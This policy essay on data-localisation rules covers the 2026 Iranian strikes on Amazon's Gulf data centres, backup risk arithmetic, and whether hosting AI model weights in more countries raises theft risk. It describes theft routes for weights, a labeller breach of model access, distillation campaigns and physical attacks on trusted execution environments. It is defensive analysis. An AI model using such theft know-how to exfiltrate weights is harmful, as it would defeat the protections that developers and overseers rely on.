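The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases, and on 1 March its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Another strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. A day later it blamed drones and described structural damage, power cuts and water damage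 from firefighting.

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three "availability zones". The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one shouldn't spread to the next, but all lie within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). A customer who keeps copies in two zones can keep running if either one fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones, and some services in the third also faltered because they depended on the other two. By 3 March, at least 25 Amazon services were down and 34 were running badly, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

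| What failed | For how long |
|---|---|
| Mobile app and call centre of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) | About 48 hours |
| Careem and Talabat (rides and deliveries), Hubpay and Alaan (payments), Sarwa (share trading) | A few days at most |
| Amazon's UAE region | Months; repairs were still going on in September |
| Amazon's Bahrain region | Completely offline since April |
| Data kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones | Lost for good |

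ADCB (2026) kept its branches, cash machines, cards and web banking running throughout. It didn't say what caused the failure, but Reuters counted the bank among those affected by the Amazon outage, according to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*. Customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD also lost access to some digital services. On 5 March the central bank's governor said that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide", according to Nagraj (2026), *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*. That may have been true by then, but ADCB had apologised the day before for two days of disruption.

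In April another attack disrupted a second zone in Amazon's Bahrain region and took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September Amazon admitted it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Amazon said the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that the company hasn't revealed how much data it lost or how many customers lost data. Most customers had already restored their systems elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

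### Advice that banks needed permission to follow

In the first week, EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reported that Amazon "strongly recommends" moving to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia, and that it advised customers to use distant backups to restore any data they couldn't reach. Several of the apps in the table recovered by moving abroad. So did EnterpriseAM, a business news site, which filled in the missing data by hand from copies on its own machines. Companies with no such copies had a harder time, because Amazon's main storage service began accepting new files before it could reliably return the old ones.

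The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) requires each bank to keep its "Master System of Record", which includes all its confidential customer data, in the UAE at all times. The rule doesn't completely forbid a second copy abroad, but a bank needs the central bank's approval and each customer's prior written consent to share confidential data outside the country. A bank would have to get these permissions before an outage, because it could not collect every customer's consent while its app was down.

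*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes banks, hospitals and government agencies under such rules as being in a "lose-lose" position, because they couldn't legally move abroad and had to wait for the local sites to recover. That follows from the rules, but Christian names no organisation that was stuck this way. ADCB restored its app in two days, possibly without moving any records abroad.

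The central bank then relaxed its rule by giving banks short-term "no-objection certificates" to move some data to foreign data centres, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which found no similar step elsewhere in the Gulf. Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication, that the regulator was deciding case by case and had not changed its policy permanently. Some banks had asked to use recovery sites abroad as a precaution, although the strikes hadn't affected their systems.

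The waiver is good evidence that the strict rule was a liability in wartime, since the regulator that wrote it suspended part of it within ten days of the first strike. The rule already allowed a safer arrangement, in which a branch of a foreign bank may, with the central bank's approval, keep its main records abroad if it updates a copy in the UAE at least daily. If every server in the country were lost, such a branch would lose at most a day's worth of local records, while a domestic bank that kept everything at home could lose all its records.

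### Ukraine's servers and South Korea's fire

Ukraine made a similar change earlier and on a larger scale. Its law had required important government data to stay on servers in the country. Parliament passed a law on cloud services a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. On 12 March, the cabinet allowed public bodies to put state registers and backups on servers abroad while martial law lasted. Microsoft, which helped with the move, says Russia aimed an early cruise missile attack at a government data centre. Amazon sent in suitcase-sized storage devices to carry copies out. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved about four petabytes (four million gigabytes) of customer data abroad in less than 45 days.

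Ukraine's government could copy its data abroad because most of its servers were still working when it changed the rules. The UAE's banks got their waiver after the drones had hit, when nobody could copy the data on the burnt machines. A government that plans to lift its hosting rule in an emergency therefore relies on having enough time to copy its data before the servers are destroyed.

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at South Korea's state data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The government first counted 647 systems offline and later 709, including postal banking and mobile identity cards. Some took months to restore. The fire also destroyed the G-Drive, an online storage system where about 125,000 officials kept their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building, because the government had considered it too large to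 copy.

The Daejeon fire is weaker evidence against hosting rules than the Gulf strikes are, because the mistake was keeping everything in one building. South Korea had other government data centres, in Gwangju and Daegu, and a copy in either would have survived. A copy abroad is worth the extra trouble only as protection against events that can destroy several sites in the same country.

### Two sites at home, or one abroad?

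Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a national event, such as a war, that destroys every site in a country. Each site also has its own 2% chance of burning down or flooding, independently of the others. The chance of losing a single home site in a given year is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, or about 3%.

With two home sites, the owner loses both if the national event happens, or if it doesn't but both sites fail separately:

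0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02² ≈ 0.0104, or about 1.04%.

If one site is at home and the other is in a country with the same risks but separate wars, both have to fail independently:

0.0298² ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%.

| Where the copies are | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One site at home | 2.98% |
| Two sites at home | 1.04% |
| Three sites at home | 1.00% |
| One at home, one in a neighbouring country that shares half its national disasters | 0.56% |
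| One at home, one in a country with separate risks | 0.09% |

A second domestic site removes most of the risk from fires, but a third adds almost no protection, because the national event has a 1% chance of happening and would destroy every domestic site. Keeping the second copy abroad makes total loss about twelve times less likely than keeping both at home.

The choice of foreign country matters because one event can hit both countries. In the fourth row, half of the events that destroy all the sites in one country also destroy all those in the other, which removes most of the benefit of using a second country. A company that had backed up its UAE data in Bahrain would have had both copies in countries that were attacked on the same weekend.

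Real risks are harder to estimate than these. Few countries can say whether their chance of such a war is 1% a year or 0.1%. At 0.1%, the joint risk for the two home sites would be much lower, at about 0.14%. Most wars don't destroy every data centre in a country. For a peaceful country with sites far apart, the gain from hosting abroad may not be worth the legal trouble.

### Was it the location or the owner?

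*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the strikes weaken the case for pursuing sovereignty by keeping data at home. A large cloud company could offer its customers working data centres in other countries as soon as the local ones failed, which no provider confined to one country can do. RUSI also points to Ukraine, and to Estonia's "data embassy", a backup of state records held in Luxembourg under Estonian control.

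Amazon's later losses supported its advice to move to its other regions, since anyone who stayed and kept data only in Bahrain has lost it. Amazon also had a commercial reason to give that advice, because a customer who moved from Dubai to Frankfurt kept paying Amazon.

RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the data centres on purpose, and part of the reason may have been that they were American. After the attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. An American company's data centre might therefore attract a missile that a local company's wouldn't. If so, a hosting rule that gets American companies to build data centres in a country also brings targets there, which is an argument for local ownership.

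The American military's use of commercial clouds adds to the danger. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence work with Anthropic's Claude. An Iranian agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was meant to find out what such centres did for the enemy. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether any military work ran in the buildings it hit. A hospital can't find out whether its systems share a building with military work, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each one's work runs.

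Using a local operator gives only partial protection. In July Iran struck two more sites in Bahrain, and one of them, in Askar, was run by the local telecoms company Batelco, according to ICTbusiness. It housed Amazon's equipment, which may be why Iran chose it. Fully domestic servers might have been safer in this war, because Iran wanted to hurt American companies, but they were no safer in Ukraine, where Russia was fighting the government that owned them.

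RUSI also finds that most governments don't know which data centres their critical services depend on, or where those data centres are. Without that information, they can't judge how much harm a strike would do. A rule that only required providers to disclose locations would supply it without requiring them to move any servers.

### When the foreign copy is out of reach

A defender of hosting rules can reply that a copy abroad is useless if the country can't connect to it. Seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. By March Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Yemen's Houthi movement was again threatening ships in the Red Sea. Doug Madory, an internet traffic analyst at the monitoring company Kentik, warned that closing both routes at once would cause disruption worldwide. Gulf companies were sending their traffic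 to India and Singapore at the time, so damage to the remaining cables could have cut them off a second time.

The foreign host might also refuse to serve the country. The United States had Anthropic's newest models switched off for foreigners in June 2026, and a host state at war, or under pressure from a country that is, could similarly cut off access to a foreign bank's backup. It could also demand the bank's records. The UAE recognizes this risk in its own rule, which requires a bank that sends data abroad to have its customers acknowledge in writing that the data might be subject to foreign legal proceedings.

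These are good reasons to keep a working copy at home, but they don't justify banning the one abroad. In the invented example, when the first home site is lost, the second is lost too about 35% of the time. The foreign site is therefore the better partner as long as the chance that it is unavailable when needed, for any reason, is below 35%. That margin easily allows for faulty cables and unfriendly governments in peacetime, but it is narrower in a war, because an enemy that bombs data centres may attack the cables in the same week.

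The Gulf strikes were a fairly mild test of this. Companies that moved abroad were back online within days, so the connections evidently held. A cut cable only delays access to a surviving copy, while a fire in the only building that holds the records destroys them. Hospitals need protection against both, since a doctor can't wait a month for a ship to repair the cable before seeing a patient's medication list.

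### Moving the weights and replacing the chips

AI changes this calculation because its most valuable file, the model's weights, is small and its hardware is scarce. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be copied in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Copying South Korea's G-Drive at that speed would have taken eight days. The weights also stay the same until the next version, so a backup doesn't have to be updated every few seconds as a bank's does. Copying them in advance is easy, although each extra copy of a closed model gives thieves another target.

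The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same distinction about the Gulf strikes. "Data is easy," he told EnterpriseAM for *Can the UAE retain its AI investment darling reputation*, because there are ways to protect it. He said protecting physical infrastructure in wartime is much harder, and companies can't do it alone. A saved model is useless without chips to run it. Amazon, the world's largest cloud company, still hadn't finished replacing its equipment in the UAE after six months. A government that lost its AI chips would have to buy new ones, perhaps with a foreign export licence, and find a building with enough electricity and cooling.

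Renting chips abroad is quicker if any are available. The Oxford researchers found that the large public clouds they counted had AI chips in only 33 countries, and after a national attack every bank, ministry and hospital in country A would want the same spare capacity on the same day. Jeff Cooper, a cloud specialist also quoted by EnterpriseAM, compares two ways to prepare. A company can run two synchronised sites all the time, which costs a lot, or keep a standby site switched off until it needs it, which is cheaper but means some downtime. With AI, even an idle standby site is expensive, because the company has to keep paying for unused chips. If it doesn't, another customer may be using them when the war starts.

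Large AI data centres are hard to hide or defend. An attacker can stop one by hitting only its outdoor cooling units. Cooper suggests underground construction, blast-resistant shells and nets against drones, and the UAE is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy than one large campus. Spreading the work across sites is practical for inference, where each request needs only a few machines, but much less practical for training the largest models, which requires thousands of chips to communicate constantly.

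The open-weight fallback that would keep the hospital running through a cut-off would help here too, if the hospital ran a smaller model on a few machines in its basement and had the full one available abroad. The smaller model could draft discharge letters while the cables were down. To use the larger one, the hospital would have to send patients' notes out of the country, which requires an exemption under a rule like the UAE's health data law. The central bank's certificates covered banks, not hospitals. Health regulators could issue such an exemption in advance, naming the foreign sites and the emergency that would trigger it, so that doctors wouldn't have to wait for a waiver during the emergency.

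## Does storing weights in more countries make them easier to steal?

A backup of the weights abroad can keep a hospital's AI running through a war, but it is also one more copy to guard. Hosting rules also add copies. If thirty countries had such rules, there could be that many sites to protect.

### Why one copy is enough

Most of the cost of a model is in making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights pays none of that. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but these are cheap to rent by comparison. The thief also needs the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), which the weights may reveal.

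A developer can't monitor, update or switch off a stolen copy of its weights.

RAND counts one clear leak of a leading model's weights and a second that is open to debate. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers when the weights appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the leaked copy was one the developer had given to outsiders, and a hosting rule can require something similar. But two leaks are a small sample, and it would not include thefts by spy agencies, which wouldn't post their copies online. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

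### RAND's five levels

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The experts then judged how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
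|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres; monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
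| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks |

The security levels are based on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a powerful state that had made the theft a priority. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products.

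RAND lists stealing an additional, less secure copy of the weights as a separate method of theft, because excellent security at headquarters does not protect a copy stored elsewhere. It recommends that developers keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, starting at SL2, since many other protections depend on this. A hosting rule pushes developers to spread copies across more systems.

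### How well developers protect their weights now

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. The estimate is informal because companies don't publish their levels, but Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with the developers' security staff.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its most capable models against most attackers outside governments, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. This aim did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, around ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to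 the systems that process weights. In RAND's terms, this is roughly SL3 without protection from the best-placed insiders.

The exclusions were still there six months later. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, adds that Anthropic thinks no leading developer can currently withstand such attackers. It also notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten main security measures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects to leaving states out of scope. Anthropic recommends that the industry prevent harm from stolen weights even when malicious insiders have a high level of access, which goes further than its own current practice.

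Other companies had promised less when Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compared their commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures. Their actual security may have been better than they promised, and both companies have had more than a year to improve it.

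Anthropic is also experimenting with much stricter security. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It hadn't yet worked on equally strict physical security for the prototypes. It added physical security to its goals as it began building more of its own data centres.

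Under a hosting rule passed today, companies that don't claim to be safe from foreign intelligence services at home would have to protect their weights in more countries.

### What the highest level asks of a building

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a site would need to resist the strongest attackers. Such an attack would be equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything publicly known. The document is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force and concentrates on the parts that take longest to prepare.

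To build such a site in country A's capital, the developer would need walls, a floor and a ceiling that form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, because computers give off faint signals that a spy can pick up. The racks holding the machines that process the weights would need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Staff would enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in.

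The draft sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. If a technician came to repair the cooling, they would have to watch the technician for the whole visit.

The site's network could connect only to other sites that met the same standard, over encrypted links. Within the network, the weights would stay in a "weight enclave", a smaller isolated system inside a single building. Only tested and digitally signed software could run there, and physical limits on its connections would prevent anyone from sending out a file as large as the weights. To move the weights to another enclave, staff would have to carry them on encrypted disks.

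The chips may take longer to produce than the building, because their makers have to design in the security features before manufacturing starts. Thiergart and colleagues find that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of these protections, and that the makers of commercial chips don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. The task force therefore aims only to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Companies couldn't build a site like this if a law gave them a year to comply.

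The hospital could not use one either, because the draft's isolated network is for training models and the developer's internal work, and a doctor's request from outside would never reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that can answer outside requests, and designers are working on them, but most hospitals will get their AI from ordinary commercial data centres for some time.

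Cost is another obstacle. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States to cost tens of billions of dollars and require considerable government help. A small site that only runs finished models would cost less, but thirty governments are unlikely to each pay for one.

### More staff and more contractors

The most obvious effect of storing weights at more ordinary commercial sites is that more people get near them. Some of RAND's experts wanted each developer to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Thirty national sites with three such people each would have ninety. Software that lets staff run a model without copying its file would reduce the danger, but guards, cleaners and electricians would still have physical access to the building.

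In April 2026, workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a digital key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. The breach was not at a data centre, and the workers could use the models but not copy the weights. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, rud.is reports. The incident suggests that a breach at an outside company can go unnoticed for weeks, even when the developer reacts quickly once it knows.

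Most developers also rely on cloud companies to run their models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them. A senior executive at a cloud company might be able to order staff to copy the weights. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that its policy excluded sophisticated insiders, which the post interprets as including executives at its cloud suppliers. The reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke its commitments, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to steal.

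Hosting rules can make weights easier to steal by limiting which suppliers a developer may use. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds chips at companies with uneven security. Growing demand for AI would cause this even without hosting rules, but a developer that can choose its suppliers freely can avoid the least secure ones. If country A requires a locally owned operator and has only two, the developer has to use one of them or leave the market.

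Rules about staff can also make weights harder to protect. The SL5 draft requires someone from the top tier to take part in every sensitive operation on the weights. If A also required all staff to be its own citizens, the developer couldn't send in people it had vetted and worked with for years, and would have to find and vet new people in A.

Spies may also rent servers in foreign data centres. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company doesn't need to hack Silicon Valley if it can rent "the server next door". Renting a server doesn't give a spy the weights on the neighbouring one, but it does give them a legitimate reason to be on the premises or the network.

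### When the host state wants the weights

The host country's own government could steal the weights. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacks secretly from abroad, but it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such attacks at home.

The government could send police into the building with a warrant, order an administrator to give up a password and forbid the staff to tell the developer, all without needing a secret software flaw. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Under the SL5 draft, guards should answer an alarm within minutes, but they could hardly stop the police. Background checks could also become a weakness. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and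 in A that help might have to come from the government the developer is worried about.

The developer could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in country B. That would protect the weights if someone unplugged the disk and carried it away, but not the working copy that the hospital uses. Confidential computing is meant to protect that copy.

If a government were caught taking the weights, developers would stop sending it new models, and B might stop selling it chips. Most democracies would probably decide that the theft wasn't worth it, especially if they could buy access to the model anyway. The developer can also reconsider hosting in A before each release, since last year's weights lose much of their value when a better model comes out. But a hosting law may outlast the government that passed it, and a developer that has built a data centre in A will find it expensive to leave.

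Keeping all the weights in country B doesn't remove the danger, because B's government has the same powers over its territory as other governments have over theirs. But the developer then has to worry about one government instead of thirty.

The regulatory access described earlier can add to this danger, because a health inspector who can walk in and check which model is running needs some of the same access as an intelligence officer who wants to copy it. The developer could reduce the overlap by giving the inspector only a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector could compare it with the fingerprint of the tested model without handling the weights. This works only if A's law limits the inspector to the fingerprint and the government obeys that law.

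### Ten sites at 2% each

Some invented numbers help to show how quickly the risk could grow. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2% chance of losing them to a thief in any year, independently of the others. With *n* sites, the chance that at least one thief succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One | 2% |
| Ten | 18.3% |
| Twenty-five | 39.7% |
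| Ten, one of them with a 15% chance | 29.1% |

Nobody has the data to say whether 2% is realistic. RAND's scores describe how likely a single attack is to succeed, not how many attacks there will be.

The last row of the table matters most for hosting rules. Nine ordinary sites have a combined risk of 16.6%. A tenth ordinary site raises it to 18.3%, while one with a 15% chance of theft raises it to 29.1%. The weak site adds about as much risk as eight ordinary ones. A single site run by an inexperienced operator is therefore a bigger concern for a developer than a twentieth well-run site in a country with strong courts.

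### When one flaw opens every site

The formula assumes that each site's risk of theft is independent of the others', but a developer usually runs much the same software at every site. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used a flaw in Windows to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A similar flaw in the software that runs AI models could expose all ten sites on the same day.

Shared flaws make extra sites less important than the table suggests. A thief needs only one copy, so he gains little from nine more sites with the same flaws. If the whole 2% came from flaws that all the sites shared, ten sites would be no riskier than one. This differs from the earlier example about backups, where shared dangers hurt the owner because he needed at least one copy to survive.

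Suppose instead that about half of each site's risk comes from shared flaws and half from local problems, such as a bribed guard. There is then a 1% chance of a flaw that opens every site, and each site has its own separate 1% chance. With ten sites the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.105, or 10.5%.

That is well below 18.3% but five times the risk of a single site. Hosting rules increase the local half of the risk, because it includes the contractors, the guards and the host state.

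The 2% may also be too low because the sites share software. Attackers will work harder to find a flaw that opens all ten sites, since they can use it wherever the guards are least alert. The developer has to fix the flaw at every site before an attacker reaches the one fixed last.

Attackers also choose their targets deliberately. If only one group wanted the weights and it could try one site a year, ten equally secure sites would be no riskier than one. If one of the ten were weaker, with a 15% chance of theft, the group would try that one, and the total risk would be 15%. The weakest site matters a great deal under either assumption.

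### Many copies exist already

Defenders of hosting rules can reply that developers were storing their weights in many places long before any government required it. In February 2026 Anthropic was serving its main models itself and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which advertise regional hosting. If a model already runs in a country, a rule requiring it to run there adds no new copy.

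Even a new site may add little risk for a developer that already has many. Under the simple formula, a twenty-sixth site raises the yearly risk from 39.7% to 40.9%. Developers don't publish how many sites hold each model's weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a new law would take a developer from two sites to three or from forty to forty-one. A fast-growing developer needs more data centres anyway, so a hosting rule may change where it builds the next one but not how many it builds.

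This argument is fairly strong for a large market like the EU, where a developer would want servers for commercial reasons. It is weaker for a small country that no developer would otherwise have chosen. It also doesn't apply to models that developers withhold from general release because the models are dangerous. Such a model may exist at only a few sites, so each extra site makes a larger difference to the risk of theft.

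A national site could be safer than competing commercial ones. One American example is Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, which runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret information. Its users need security clearances and must work from approved networks. This local hosting gave the government tighter security but less oversight from the developer, since in February Anthropic wasn't monitoring how the model was being used.

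But a strict site protects only its own copy. Suppose A builds one with a yearly risk of 0.2%. If the new site replaces one of ten ordinary sites, the total risk falls from 18.3% to 16.8%. If it becomes an eleventh site, the total rises to 18.5%. A government can make its own data centre very secure and still leave the world's total risk almost unchanged, because a thief can steal the weights from one of the other ten.

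One possible advantage of smaller sites is that a developer can set a tighter limit on how fast data leaves the building, because a site that serves one small country has less outgoing traffic than a global one. One megabit a second is enough to send text to several hundred people at once. At that speed, a thief would need about 185 days to send out a two-terabyte model, even using the whole connection, which would give security staff time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive. The limits also would not stop someone from carrying out a disk that holds the weights.

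A hosting rule could require good security as well as a location, but legislators have no finished standard to refer to. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends developing one in phases, which governments could then write into purchasing and export rules. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, except at classified sites, existing standards rarely protect enough against spies who pick up signals from equipment. It also finds that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Speakers at a July workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), presented the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. For now, a country that wants local hosting without weak security could require the developer's written approval of each site. That would give the developer a veto, which a government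 seeking independence may not want to concede.

### Secrets that leave by other routes

Even perfect protection for the weights wouldn't keep a developer's lead safe, because a rival who learns the developer's methods can use them to build a new model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, examines methods that make models better, such as more efficient ways to train them.

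These insights are harder to guard than weights, which sit in one large file, because they are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal them and define five levels of protection modelled on the levels for weights. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know a complete method. At the top levels this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which researchers would resent and which would slow them down.

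A rule that only requires inference in A has little effect on this kind of leak. The site needs the weights and the software that runs them, and that software may contain valuable tricks, but it doesn't need the researchers who know how the developer trained the model. A rule that required training or research in A would expose much more, because the people with that knowledge would have to work there or explain it to colleagues who did.

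Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to many questions, a technique called distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of doing this to American models through millions of requests, many of them sent through cloud services and intermediaries that disguised who was asking. The location of the weights gave no protection against this. But if developers get better at blocking such requests, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison, as Anthropic expects, and security at each site will matter more.

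## Can a model be hosted abroad without exposing its weights?

Cloud companies and AI developers offer several ways to host a model inside a country that are meant to prevent anyone there from copying its weights. They differ in who holds the weights, who holds the decryption keys, who can switch the model off and what the host state could seize. The keys matter most, because whoever holds them can keep a thief from using the weights and can also shut the model down.

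### Running a model on someone else's machine

A developer can encrypt a stored copy of the weights and send it anywhere, but chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they aren't yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Confidential computing therefore decrypts the weights only inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of the machine that even its own operating system can't read.

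Suppose the hospital's model has to run in a data centre in country A, and the developer in country B doesn't fully trust the company that runs it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the process would go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to A, where it can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The operator in A starts a small program, the loader, in the protected part of the machine. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of this software and signs it, which engineers call attestation.
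3. The loader sends the signed fingerprint to the developer's key service.
4. The service checks that the hardware is genuine and that the developer has approved this software. It then sends the key in a form that only this loader can open.
5. The loader unlocks the weights in protected memory, and the model starts answering the hospital's requests.

The operator now has the machine and an encrypted file, while the developer controls the key.

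On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection covers the weights in the main processor, in the AI chips and on the links between them (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that it slows a small model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, has published a design for running closed models on customers' own premises in this way.

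The loader handles both the weights and the patients' notes, so both sides need to know what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to read its source code, build the program themselves and compare it with the one that is running. A's health regulator could take part in this check without access to the weights.

The same hardware can hide the notes from the developer. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing "Private Inference" with a small group of customers. It isolates their data while the model runs so that OpenAI's staff can't see it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. If this works, it weakens the privacy argument for hosting rules, because OpenAI couldn't read the hospital's notes whichever country the model ran in. An American court might order OpenAI to change the software, but that would change its fingerprint, and the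 hospital's computers could then refuse to send anything. In September, Anthropic announced a different service that keeps customers' stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys.

### Who keeps the key?

The easiest place to keep the key to the weights is the key service of the cloud that hosts the model. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the access rules to let himself unlock the weights. If the cloud company is in A, a court in A might also order it to unlock them.

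The developer can avoid both problems by running the key service on its own machine in B, but it then has to build a very secure system and connect it to A over the internet. A third option is to create the key inside the protected environment and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is difficult because some current systems have no protected storage that survives a restart, so the machine has to stay on to keep the key.

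A developer that controls the key service can cut the hospital off, though perhaps not at once, because a model that is already running has its key. If the US government repeated the June 2026 suspension, running copies could continue unless the developer had built in a remote stop, but the operator couldn't restart a machine after a power cut or add new ones.

The two sides could bargain over how long a key lasts. If the software renewed its key every week and each key lasted 90 days, the hospital would have at least 83 days after a cut-off to find another model. But if the developer discovered that the model was dangerous, it might have to wait 90 days for the last copy to stop.

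They could also split the key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret among five parties so that any three can reconstruct it. If A, B and three other countries each held a piece, no single government could unlock the model or stop the others from unlocking it. But any three could together unlock the weights for themselves, so a developer would want to choose the countries carefully.

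### When the attacker has the machine

Confidential computing is useful against remote hackers and curious administrators, but much weaker against someone who physically has the machine. In 2025 researchers showed that someone who attached a device to a server's memory could extract secrets from protected environments on recent Intel and AMD processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, according to SecurityWeek. So a developer whose key service receives a valid-looking fingerprint can't be certain that it came from a protected machine.

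Intel (2025) replied that its products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD took the same position. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chipmakers have accepted this weakness in exchange for speed. A software update won't fix it, because removing the main cause would require hardware changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

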